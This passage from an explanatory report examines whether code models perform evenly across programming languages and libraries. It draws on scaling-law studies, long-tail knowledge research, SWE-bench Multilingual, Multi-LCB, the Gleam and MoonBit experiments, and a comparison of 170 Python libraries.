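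But both laws describe averages over large amounts of text. Yang and colleagues studied seven widely used languages and acknowledge that their results may not extend to languages with little training data. A law fitted between 2 and 64 billion tokens may not hold for a language with a few million. Their largest model also had 14 billion parameters, while they say the leading code models have over 100 billion.

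### Why models learn rare facts worse

Grammar is the easier part of a new language for a model to learn, because the same keywords and brackets recur in every file. Even a modest amount of code contains thousands of examples of them. The names of library functions are harder to learn, because each name appears only where somebody uses that function, and the rest of the language gives few clues to it. Training on billions of other tokens also changes the same weights, which can weaken what the model learned from a few examples.

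Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this effect with factual questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used entity linking, which identifies the people, places and things a passage mentions, to count the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to do well on questions with few such documents. Models depended less on what they had memorized when they were given relevant documents along with the question.

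A correlation like this could arise because obscure facts are also harder in some other way. However, *CoLoTa* (2025), which introduces a test of commonsense reasoning about obscure subjects, describes the relationship that Kandpal and colleagues found as both correlational and causal.

The best-known early evidence for code is CloudAPIBench, a benchmark introduced in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain et al., 2024). It tests whether a model can write valid calls to cloud services, which let programs use computers and storage in a provider's data centers. The researchers counted how often each API occurs in The Stack v2, a large public collection of source code, and divided the APIs into high, medium and low frequency. They then checked the models' calls against stubs, which are stand-ins for each API that they built from the official documentation to capture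 its correct usage.

The models did very well on common APIs, but their accuracy dropped sharply on rare ones. This happened even to models with strong scores on HumanEval, a set of short general programming tasks, so general programming skill did not make up for missing facts about the rare APIs.

CloudAPIBench tested models from 2024 and earlier, so its scores are out of date. Rare APIs may also have more complicated parameters than common ones, although Jain and colleagues tried to include calls of varying complexity. And the test is harder than ordinary coding work because models must recall functions that a coding agent could look up.

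More recent evidence suggests that the pattern persists in newer models. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on rare knowledge of all kinds, not only code. It concludes that scaling has raised average performance, but that models still fail on knowledge that is infrequent, specialized or tied to a particular time. It also calls these failures "poorly characterized", which fairly describes failures with libraries.

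### A worked example

Suppose a model's error rate when it calls a library's functions from memory is proportional to *n*^−0.3, where *n* is the number of examples of the library in the model's training data. The exponent is only an illustration. Ten times as much data would then roughly halve the error rate. If the amount of code follows Zipf's law, the package ranked 10,000th has 1/10,000 as much data as the most popular one, so its error rate would be 10,000^0.3, or about 16, times as high.

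The table applies the formula to two imaginary models. The weaker one gets 2% of calls wrong with the most popular package, and the stronger one gets 0.1% wrong. I assume that a program makes 20 calls and that errors are independent.

| Package's rank | Weaker model: errors per call | All 20 calls right | Stronger model: errors per call | All 20 calls right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 67% | 0.1% | 98% |
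| 10 | 4% | 44% | 0.2% | 96% |
| 100 | 8% | 19% | 0.4% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 3% | 0.8% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 32% | Under 0.1% | 1.6% | 72% |

The rare package has 16 times the error rate of the popular one in both cases. With the weaker model it is practically unusable, but the stronger model usually gets the whole program right. Whether the gap appears to be closing therefore depends on whether people compare error rates or working programs. A programmer who runs the code and fixes what fails would be happy with a 72% success rate, but the prediction that assistants will be equally expert in every language and library would still be false.

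The result is very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the error rate for the library with 1/10,000 of the data would be only 2.5 times as high. With 0.69, the data exponent that Yang and colleagues fitted, it would be about 550 times as high. Their exponent describes the average loss over all kinds of tokens, so it should not be used for function names, but the range shows that we can conclude little from the general shape of the curve.

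The formula also fails in several ways. When *n* is zero it gives an infinite error rate, although a real model can sometimes guess a function it has never seen. A model that knows read_csv has a good chance of guessing that pandas loads JSON files with read_json. Some examples also teach more than others. One page of documentation that lists every function may teach a model more than a thousand near-identical files that call only two of them. Larger models learn more from the same number of examples, as Kandpal and colleagues found, so one curve does not fit every model. Finally, the formula leaves out other languages and libraries, although much of what a model learns about one is useful in another.

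### Learning from related languages

Yang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training models on pairs of languages. They trained one group of models on the same 64 billion tokens of a single language twice, and other models on those tokens once plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. They measured the loss on the first language alone. If the mixed training gave a lower loss, code in the second language helped more than a second pass through the first.

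Replacing repeated data with code from another language lowered the loss in six of the seven languages. JavaScript's loss fell from 0.542 to 0.517, or about 5%, when TypeScript replaced the repeated data, and TypeScript gained about 3% from JavaScript. That they help each other is unsurprising, because TypeScript is JavaScript with type declarations added and the two share most of their libraries. Java gained far more from C#, and its loss fell from 0.903 to 0.718, or about 20%.

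The Java result is probably not typical. Java had one of the lowest irreducible losses in the same paper, yet its loss after 128 billion tokens was much higher than JavaScript's. That suggests something unusual about the Java code or how it was split for testing. A gain of 3% to 5% seems a safer estimate of what a closely related language can add.

Python was the exception. Java helped it slightly, but the other five languages raised its loss by between 0.007 and 0.021. Python code did help the models learn Java and JavaScript. This asymmetry is good news for rare languages, because Python has an enormous amount of code to learn from.

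The experiment's conditions were still far from those of a rare language. Each model was trained on 64 billion tokens of its target language, which is plenty, and the comparison was with repeated code rather than new code. Transfer may matter more when a language has very little code, since a model then has to learn the grammar and common algorithms from other languages. But transfer helps only with what the languages share. C# may teach a model how classes work in Java, but not the names of the functions in a Java library.

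Transfer can also cause errors. The method for grouping the rows of a table is called groupby in the pandas library and group_by in Polars, a newer alternative. A model that has seen far more pandas code is likely to write groupby in both. ChatGPT's early mistake with Eiffel loops may have had a similar cause, since the "do" it wrote is common in other languages.

### Making more code

Developers can also address the shortage by generating code. They can ask a model to translate Python programs into a rare language, run the translations against tests, and train on those that pass. Without the tests, the new training data would repeat the model's mistakes. The method works best when the model already knows the language well enough to get some translations right.

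Yang and colleagues measured how much translations help models learn to program. Their training set contained 900 billion tokens of code, in which Python programs had equivalents in the six other languages. They do not say whether people or software wrote the translations. The researchers trained one set of models on this code in random order and another set on the same code with each program joined to its translation. They then tested both sets on MultiPL-E, a benchmark of similar short tasks in many languages.

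| Language | Pass rate, random order | Pass rate, translations together |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 34.2% | 26.2% |
| Java | 14.6% | 32.3% |
| JavaScript | 36.0% | 37.3% |
| TypeScript | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| C# | 37.3% | 32.9% |
| Average | 32.5% | 33.8% |

These figures are for the largest models in this test, which have 7 billion parameters. Java's pass rate more than doubled, but Python's and C#'s fell. Without Java, the average would have dropped by almost three points. The method therefore greatly improved the model in a language where it was doing badly, but made it somewhat worse in languages where it was doing well. With 3 billion parameters, Java's pass rate also rose greatly, from 7.0% to 22.8%, but Python's rose too, so it is less certain that the method harms stronger languages than that it helps weak ones.

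A related result may be more useful for rare languages. The training data paired every other language with Python, but contained no pairs without Python, such as Java and Go. To test translation between the unpaired languages, three software engineers chose 50 Python files and human annotators rewrote them in the other six languages. Training on code placed together with its translation lowered the loss even on language pairs missing from training. Yang and colleagues think the model used Python as a bridge. If this carries over to smaller languages, a developer could connect a rare language to all the others by translating only between it and Python.

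Synthetic code is harder to produce for libraries than for languages. A sorting program has an equivalent in every language, but a call to a specialized chemistry package may have none. To produce synthetic code for that package, somebody has to install it, supply its documentation and write tests that check the results. Developers have less reason to do that work for a package with a hundred users.

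Even with a fixed supply of code, developers choose how much of each language to train on. Yang and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters. One trained on equal amounts of all seven languages, and the other trained on more Python and less of the languages where performance levels off early, such as Rust and Go. The second model did better on average and was not significantly worse in any language. That is encouraging for these seven languages, but a developer who aims for the best average across them has no particular reason to include any others.

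### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of the training data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress at prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI, because most other methods use abilities that come from pretraining.

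GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this sample and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities (strictly, geometric means, calculated as e^−*L*) of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

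Most of the improvement is very recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the right token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

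Part of this pattern may come from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its sample is small. The newsletter's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts that an artifact explains the shape. He mentions another possible problem: OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. If a tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. That might have hidden some progress before 2026, but it would not explain a sharp drop two years after the change.

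Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by measuring the loss of 19 models with public weights on text that appeared after their knowledge cutoffs. Losses on collections of web text, code and miscellaneous data were closely correlated, so testing on code seems to make little difference when measuring general ability. But each collection combined three datasets, and the correlations were sometimes weaker for individual datasets. A single library is a much narrower subject than any of those datasets, so results for it could differ more from the average.

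Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, although its models became far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov found that public models with the same pretraining loss improved by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The leading public models improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of the progress came from outside pretraining.

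Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to OpenAI in December with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used at most 10^26 operations in training, and many used "considerably less", according to a quotation in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. Tenobrus, who works at METR, argues in a personal post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase that AI research is speeding up largely because better methods get more out of the same computing power.

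This matters for rare libraries because nobody can quickly increase the amount of public code that uses them, but better methods can extract more from existing code. In the scaling law, this might appear as a smaller *D*₀. Halving *D*₀ has the same effect as doubling the data for every library. Errors on a library with 1/10,000 of the data would then fall by the same proportion as errors on the most popular one, so the ratio between them would stay the same. The ratio would shrink only if the new methods helped most where examples are few.

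OpenAI's loss record can't show whether that has happened. Suppose that names from rarely used libraries make up one in every 1,000 tokens of the test code, and that a model gives the right name a 5% chance on average. If the model learned those libraries well enough to raise that chance to 95%, the loss on those tokens would fall from 3.0 to 0.05, but the overall loss would fall by only 0.003, about one week of progress at the 2026 rate. The loss could also keep falling at that rate while the model learned nothing new about rare libraries.

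Even the loss on rare names would need careful interpretation, because a function's name has often appeared earlier in the file, and the model can predict it by copying. Copying is useful for editing an existing project, but when a programmer starts from an empty file, the model has to know the name already or look it up. A more informative measurement would count only the first appearance of each library function in a file and group the results by how often the library occurs in the training data.

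## How evenly do models perform across programming languages?

OpenAI's loss record averages over all the code in its sample, so it doesn't show whether a model writes Ruby as well as Python. Benchmarks with tasks in several languages measure this more directly. SWE-bench Multilingual, one of the most widely reported, covers only nine languages, all popular, and the strongest model of late 2026 fails only a few percent of its tasks. The results below for rarer languages come mostly from older or smaller models, so they show where gaps have existed but don't measure the gaps in today's best models.

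### Real repositories in nine languages

SWE-bench Multilingual consists of 300 tasks from 42 open-source projects, including web frameworks, data-processing tools and common libraries. It covers C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust, while the original SWE-bench used Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request, a change that a programmer proposed on GitHub, for example to fix a bug. A coding agent receives a description of the problem and the project as it stood before the change. The agent edits the files, and the task counts as solved only if the project then passes tests that the agent has not seen.

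An agent can use a less familiar language more easily in an existing project, because it can read thousands of lines that already compile and copy their style. But it also has to handle difficulties like build tools and code spread over many files, which short puzzles leave out.

Anthropic's recent models have the highest scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 92.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5, in a later document | 86.6% |
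| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 96.6% |

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. The first figure comes from the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic published for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026. The next three come from the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published later that year. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The figure for that model comes from LLM Reference's leaderboard *SWE-bench Multilingual*, which cites section 8.2 of the model's card. All five figures are averages over five attempts.

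The two figures for the Fable 5 generation are 5.6 points apart. The lower one may belong to Fable 5, whose safeguards passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Other scores in the same column of the later card are also slightly below those Anthropic first reported for Mythos 5. However, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were only 0.3 points apart on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference, and a change in the test setup could also have contributed. Differences of a few points between cards are therefore weak evidence of progress. The 0.4-point difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 is about one task.

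The jump to Fable 5.2 is larger. Fable 5.1 failed about 33 of the 300 tasks on an average attempt, and Fable 5.2 failed about 10.

Models from other developers score lower. LLM Reference lists 81.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash, 79.8% for Composer 2.5 from the code-editor company Cursor, and 41.9% and 30.8% for two IBM models. The developers used different agent software, which could explain small differences in score but not a range from 30.8% to 96.6%. The choice of model still matters a great deal, even in popular languages.

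### What one score can hide

Anthropic's cards for the 5 and 5.1 generations give a single score for all nine languages. A high overall score still limits how badly a model can do in any one language. At worst, all of Fable 5.2's about 10 failures could be in the same language. The table gives the lowest possible score for each language, based on SWE-bench's published task counts, which combine JavaScript and TypeScript.

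| Language | Tasks | Lowest possible score, Fable 5.1 | Lowest possible score, Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12 | 0% | 15% |
| C | 30 | 0% | 66% |
| Go | 42 | 22% | 76% |
| Java | 43 | 24% | 76% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 | 24% | 76% |
| PHP | 43 | 24% | 76% |
| Rust | 43 | 24% | 76% |
| Ruby | 44 | 26% | 77% |

These are extreme cases, and the failures are probably spread over several languages. The overall score rules out a serious weakness in Go, Java, PHP, Ruby or Rust on tasks of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about C++, which has only 12 tasks. Even a model that solved all 12 could have a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence.

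These scores are harder to compare with Python scores, because the Python and multilingual tasks come from different projects and nobody has shown that the two sets are equally difficult. Mythos 5 solved 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks that engineers had checked. It solved 92.2% of the multilingual tasks, which cover nine other languages, a gap of only 3.3 points.

Contamination may also have raised the scores somewhat, because the fixes are public. Anthropic screens its SWE-bench results for memorization, but screening can miss a memorized fix if the model writes it differently. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks written from scratch to avoid this problem. The 22-point difference between the two benchmarks shows that a model can do very well on SWE-bench Multilingual and still fail a third of the tasks on another software benchmark. It doesn't measure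 contamination, because DeepSWE's tasks are also longer.

### The same problems in twelve languages

Comparing languages fairly requires giving models the same tasks in each. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) does this with problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems that previously accepted only Python solutions. It covers twelve languages, chosen for popularity, availability of tools and variety of design: Python, C++, Java, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Rust, Ruby, PHP, Kotlin and Scala.

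Most earlier multilingual benchmarks translated each problem's tests into every language, which is slow and can introduce mistakes, since one line of Python may become many lines of Java. Ivanova and colleagues avoided translation by having every program read its input as plain text and print its answer. For a problem about choosing 2 items from 5, the input is "5 2" and the correct output is "10" in every language. The problems came from three contest sites, two of which already used this format, and the team wrote software to convert the tests from the third, LeetCode. They manually checked about 500 tasks and found none where a feature of one language made the comparison unfair.

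They tested 24 models with public weights, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model saw the problem and had to write a complete program without running it. They repeated this ten times and averaged the pass rates. The table shows results for six of the models on problems from February to May 2025. The averages over the eleven other languages are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Python | Average of the other eleven | Weakest language |
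|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | 74.0% | 63.1% | Rust, 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort (OpenAI) | 71.1% | 67.5% | Scala, 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 62.8% | Go, 55.0% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B (NVIDIA) | 64.4% | 18.9% | Rust, 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode (Alibaba) | 46.3% | 32.8% | Rust, 20.5% |
| Seed-Coder-8B (ByteDance) | 22.1% | 23.1% | PHP, 20.4% |

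The models range from NVIDIA's, which scores 45 points lower outside Python, to ByteDance's, which scores slightly higher. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 lose only about 3.5 points on average outside Python, and both do slightly better in C++ than in Python. The time limit may have helped C++, because every program had six seconds per test and C++ programs usually run much faster than Python programs that use the same method.

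The NVIDIA model is the clearest case of what Ivanova and colleagues call Python overfitting. It solved nearly two thirds of the problems in Python but almost none in Rust. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model of about the same size, solved 27.5% in Python and 24.7% in Rust. NVIDIA's model could clearly work out many of the solutions, but it could not write them in Rust. A final stage of training that concentrated on Python would produce this pattern. Anyone who chose between the two models by their Python scores would pick the weaker one for a Rust project.

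### Gaps that the amount of code does not explain

Models differ in which languages they are weak in, so the amount of public code in each language can't be the only factor. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 47.7% of the problems in Rust and 49.4% in Ruby, while GPT-OSS-120B solved about 70% in both, despite being 3 points behind in Python. The two developers could draw on much the same public code, so much of the difference probably comes from how they selected their data and trained their models.

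Some of the results can hardly be due to differences in knowledge of the language. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript but only 6.3% in JavaScript, though a programmer could turn most of those TypeScript solutions into JavaScript by deleting the type declarations. The model must have failed for some smaller reason, perhaps because of how it read the input or formatted its answer. JavaScript mostly runs in web pages, where programs rarely read text from standard input as these problems require.

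DeepSeek-R1's weakness in Go may have a similarly simple cause. Go's compiler rejects any program with an unused variable or import, which most other languages allow or only warn about. An otherwise correct solution with one leftover variable therefore scores zero. A coding agent would see the error message and delete the variable, but Multi-LCB allows no second attempt, so its scores overstate how much such mistakes would matter to someone using an agent.

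Larger models were more even, up to a point. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family with reasoning switched on, the average over the other eleven languages rose relative to Python as the models grew:

| Model | Python | Other eleven | Other eleven as a share of Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.3% | 32.8% | 71% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5% | 41.4% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 47.8% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 58.9% | 48.1% | 82% |

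The improvement stops at 32 billion parameters, although the largest model uses only part of its network for each token, so its total size exaggerates the difference in size. Longer reasoning did not close the gap either. When GPT-OSS-120B went from low to medium effort, its score rose by about 15 points both in Python (from 56.0% to 71.1%) and on average in the other languages (from 52.9% to 67.5%). More thinking helps a model find the right method, which is the same in every language, but adds little to its knowledge of a particular language such as Scala.

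Ivanova and colleagues also found that evidence of contamination varied by language, which they attribute to uneven coverage in the training data. People publish solutions to contest problems in some languages much more often than in others, so a model may have memorized an answer in Python without having seen one in Kotlin. LiveCodeBench records when each problem came out, so researchers can look for this. If a model's Python score drops sharply on problems newer than its training data but its Kotlin score hardly changes, it had probably memorized some of the Python answers. Such contamination would make a model look less even than it is. Using recent problems reduces this risk but can't remove it for models with late training cutoffs.

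None of the 24 models is among the strongest as of December 2026. A model trained this year may have seen the problems from early 2025 and their solutions, so testing it fairly would require newer problems. Multi-LCB can supply these because it automatically converts new LiveCodeBench problems.

### From Python to languages with almost no code

All twelve of those languages are popular. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) compared models' performance in popular languages, less common ones, and two that had almost no public code when the models were trained. The two were Gleam, a functional language whose first stable version appeared in March 2024, and MoonBit, a language for cloud computing whose compiler became available that December. They stood in for the private languages that some companies write for their own use, which outsiders can't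 test.

One study tested four models: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and Qwen 3 32B. The training data of the first three ended in March 2024 or earlier, when GitHub had only 560 repositories for Gleam and 7 for MoonBit. Each task gave the model a function's description and first line, and the model had to write the rest of the function.

The hardest of their three benchmarks, McEval-Hard, has 227 problems, all translated into nine languages. ChatGPT drafted the translations, and the researchers checked and corrected them. The tests for Gleam and MoonBit needed major fixes because ChatGPT wasn't proficient in either language. Gleam's creator then reviewed a random sample of 50 tasks, found no major errors, and mostly recommended style changes.

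| Group | Languages, with GitHub repositories in July 2025 | Pass rates on McEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | Python (21.5 million), Java (18.7 million) | 59–89% |
| Low-resource | R (981,000), Lua (517,000), Haskell (155,000), Julia (81,000), Racket (22,200) | 27–84% |
| No-resource | Gleam (2,900), MoonBit (400) | 0–1% |

Each range covers all four models and every language in the group. The first two ranges overlap a good deal, so a good model in a less common language could beat a poor one in Python. The best result in a low-resource language was 84%, only 5 points below the best in Python or Java, but the worst result was 32 points below the worst in those two. Models were still usable in the less common languages despite a very large difference in public code. Python has almost 1,000 times as many repositories as Racket.

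Pass rates then collapse for Gleam and MoonBit. The models may still have known something about both languages, because small mistakes add up in syntax just as they do in library calls. If a short function depends on knowing a language rule in 50 places, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time will write a correct function only about 0.5% of the time. At 99%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. A moderate improvement in knowledge can thus make a model useful in a language where it used to fail almost every time. Habits from other languages also cause errors in Gleam, which has no "for" or "while" loops, so programmers use recursion (functions that call themselves) instead.

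The pass rate of 0–1% therefore comes from models that had hardly seen these languages. By July 2025 there were five times as many Gleam repositories as in March 2024, so a model trained in 2026 has had much more Gleam code to learn from. Only a new test would show how well the strongest current models write Gleam. The 0–1% result is more relevant to a company with a private language, because its code never becomes public.

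The low-resource group matters more for the prediction that assistants will be experts in every major language. Few people would call MoonBit a major language, but R is a standard tool in statistics and could reasonably be counted as one. SWE-bench Multilingual has no tasks in R, Lua, Haskell, Julia or Racket, and none in C#, Kotlin or Scala either, so the 96.6% score does not directly measure performance in those eight languages.

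### Teaching a model a new language

Giagnorio and colleagues also tried to teach models Gleam and MoonBit. Some methods changed only the input. In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes some solved examples before the new task. With retrieval, software finds relevant passages from the language's documentation and adds them to the prompt. The other methods changed the model itself by training it further on public code from 2,159 Gleam repositories and 262 MoonBit repositories.

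To keep answers out of the training data, the researchers removed every file containing a function with the same name as one in the benchmarks. They also searched the remaining files for any eight consecutive tokens from a benchmark task, and one researcher examined the matches.

Further pretraining worked best and raised pass rates on McEval-Hard to about 15%. But it works properly only on a base model, which predicts text and has not yet been trained to follow instructions. It can make a finished assistant worse at doing what users ask. Repeating the instruction training afterwards would fix this, but most companies would not want to pay for it.

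The researchers found a much cheaper way, which is simple arithmetic on the model's weights:

*M*new = *M*language + (*M*instruct − *M*base)

Here *M*base is the original base model, *M*instruct is the version its developer trained to follow instructions, and *M*language is the base model after further training on Gleam or MoonBit. The part in brackets is the change that instruction training made to each weight. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruction-following version and 0.48 after training on Gleam. Its new value is 0.48 + (0.53 − 0.50) = 0.51. The three models must have the same architecture so that their weights correspond, and the two kinds of training must not interfere too much.

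The combined models passed more than 25% of the McEval-Hard tasks after training on very little code by the field's standards. This result is close to the 27% at the bottom of the low-resource range and supports the idea that the first examples of a language help most. A programmer would still have to fix or discard most of the models' functions.

These remedies don't include giving an agent the compiler and the documentation and letting it correct its own mistakes, which is probably what a programmer would try first today. Many failures in an unfamiliar language are easy to detect because the program does not compile. The study measures what models can write in one attempt, and agents could do considerably better.

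### Specialist languages

Some languages have few users but are essential in their fields. Engineers design chips in hardware description languages such as Verilog, many banks still run programs in COBOL, and factories use special languages to control machines. SWE-bench Multilingual, Multi-LCB and the Gleam and MoonBit study include none of these. Good results in Java or Ruby are weak evidence of how well models write these languages, which are often difficult in different ways. For example, a Verilog program describes circuits that all operate at the same time, while most Java code runs one step after another.

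The strongest models have had notable success with proof languages such as Lean, even though far less public code exists in these languages than in Python. Mathematicians use them to write proofs that a proof assistant can check. In its announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Proof languages have an unusual advantage because the checker finds every invalid step. A model can try again as often as necessary, and developers can use the checker's result as a reward in training. A COBOL program that calculates interest has no such checker, so somebody has to work out the correct answers.

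Fortran, an old language still common in scientific computing, appears in FrontierSWE v2, a recent benchmark of 34 projects. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on each project. One is to translate Quantum Espresso, a program for simulating materials, from Fortran to Rust. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 averaged 0.57 out of 1 over the whole benchmark, the highest of the models tested, and had no major area of weakness. That average covers many other kinds of work, so it doesn't measure skill in Fortran. The translation also mainly tests reading Fortran and writing Rust, and models may find it harder to write new Fortran.

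## How evenly do models perform across libraries?

High scores in Python are weak evidence of how well a model uses any particular Python library, because a few popular libraries dominate both public code and the benchmarks. The first large study, from September 2025, covers 170 Python libraries. About one in nine comparisons between libraries with similar functions showed a substantial difference in quality. The study's headline figure, a difference of up to 84%, comes from only two programs.

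### Benchmarks that require libraries

DS-1000, a benchmark from 2022, contains 1,000 data-science problems covering seven Python libraries, including pandas and NumPy (for arithmetic on arrays of numbers). BigCodeBench followed in 2024 with 1,140 tasks covering 139 libraries. LLM Stats' *BigCodeBench-Hard* gives an average of 2.8 libraries per task, so a model usually has to combine several. Both benchmarks run the model's program against tests. *ARBench*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, reports an average of only 1.6 tests per problem for DS-1000 and 5.6 for BigCodeBench.

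The 139 libraries include modules that come with Python. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 813 of the tasks have an external library in their reference solution. A single overall score can also hide a weakness in one library. If a model failed all ten tasks that used some library, its score would drop by less than one point.

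The latest available scores are well short of 100%. BigCodeBench has a Hard set of 148 tasks, which it describes as more challenging and closer to what users need. LM Market Cap, a website that collects benchmark results, ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first of 42 models on the Hard set, and the fourth-ranked model solves 51.1% of the tasks. For tasks from the full set, Wizwand's *Code Generation on BigCodeBench Instruct Full (train)* lists March 2026 results of 53.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48.5% for GPT-4o. None of these models had saturated BigCodeBench, but all of them are now well behind the strongest. Current leading models have no widely reported score on BigCodeBench or DS-1000.

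Low scores don't necessarily mean a model lacks knowledge of the libraries. GPT-4o reached 81.1% on the same BigCodeBench tasks when the software around it stored experience from earlier attempts, apparently over ten rounds. The model was the same, so feedback was enough to fix many of its failures. Some of that feedback may have revealed what the tests expected.

Knowing which function to call is also different from understanding what it does. ARBench tests this with 300 machine-learning tasks that forbid ready-made solutions. One task is linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits some data. With the library scikit-learn, a programmer would call LinearRegression. In ARBench the model may use only NumPy and has to implement the formula itself:

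θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs, y holds the observed values, and θ holds the line's intercept and slope. For the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Liu and colleagues found that models did well with high-level libraries but struggled to write the same methods from scratch. Reasoning models did much better. Understanding a method well enough to write it from scratch matters most with smaller libraries, which are more likely to lack a function for the job.

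### Comparing 170 Python libraries

In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the choice of library affects the quality of a model's code. They defined "AI coding proficiency" as how well a model can use a given technology. They collected libraries for 61 scenarios, such as data visualization, and two software engineering experts kept only the libraries that compete with each other. For example, TensorFlow and PyTorch compete because both are used to build neural networks, while scikit-learn is mainly for older machine learning methods and competes with neither.

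GPT-4o wrote five tasks for each scenario and checked that every competing library could do them. Each prompt specified which library to use, so five tasks for each of 170 libraries made 850 prompts. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and DeepSeek-R1) answered each prompt five times, producing 25,500 programs.

Each program received five scores from 0 to 100, and its overall score was their average:

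| Dimension | What it covers | Who or what scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Whether the program does the task | OpenAI's o1-mini, by reading the code |
| Performance | Estimated running time and memory | o1-mini |
| Reliability | Handling of errors and unusual inputs | o1-mini |
| Maintainability | How easy the code is to change | A formula based on length, branching and vocabulary |
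| Usability | How easy the code is to read | A readability model based on similar measurements |

Zhang and colleagues did not use test suites, because writing tests for every task would have taken too much work. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a program gave the right answer.

The formula for maintainability also penalizes long programs. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what the task required, but it added many checks for bad input and averaged 65.32 on maintainability. GPT-4o wrote shorter programs with more functional errors and averaged 83.82. That difference alone gives GPT-4o a 3.7-point advantage in the overall score. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first of the six models and Claude Sonnet 4 last. The ranking had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' general coding ability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that correctness benchmarks miss other aspects of quality, but the result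 may also mean that their score undervalues careful code. Comparisons between libraries have the same problem, because a library that needs more lines for the same job can get a lower score even if the model uses it perfectly.

### Where the 84% comes from

In the study's main example, GPT-4o had to read a file of map shapes, convert them to another coordinate system and save the result. One prompt specified Shapely and the other GDAL. Both libraries handle geographic data and have similar numbers of GitHub stars (users' bookmarks), with 4,400 for Shapely and 5,800 for GDAL.

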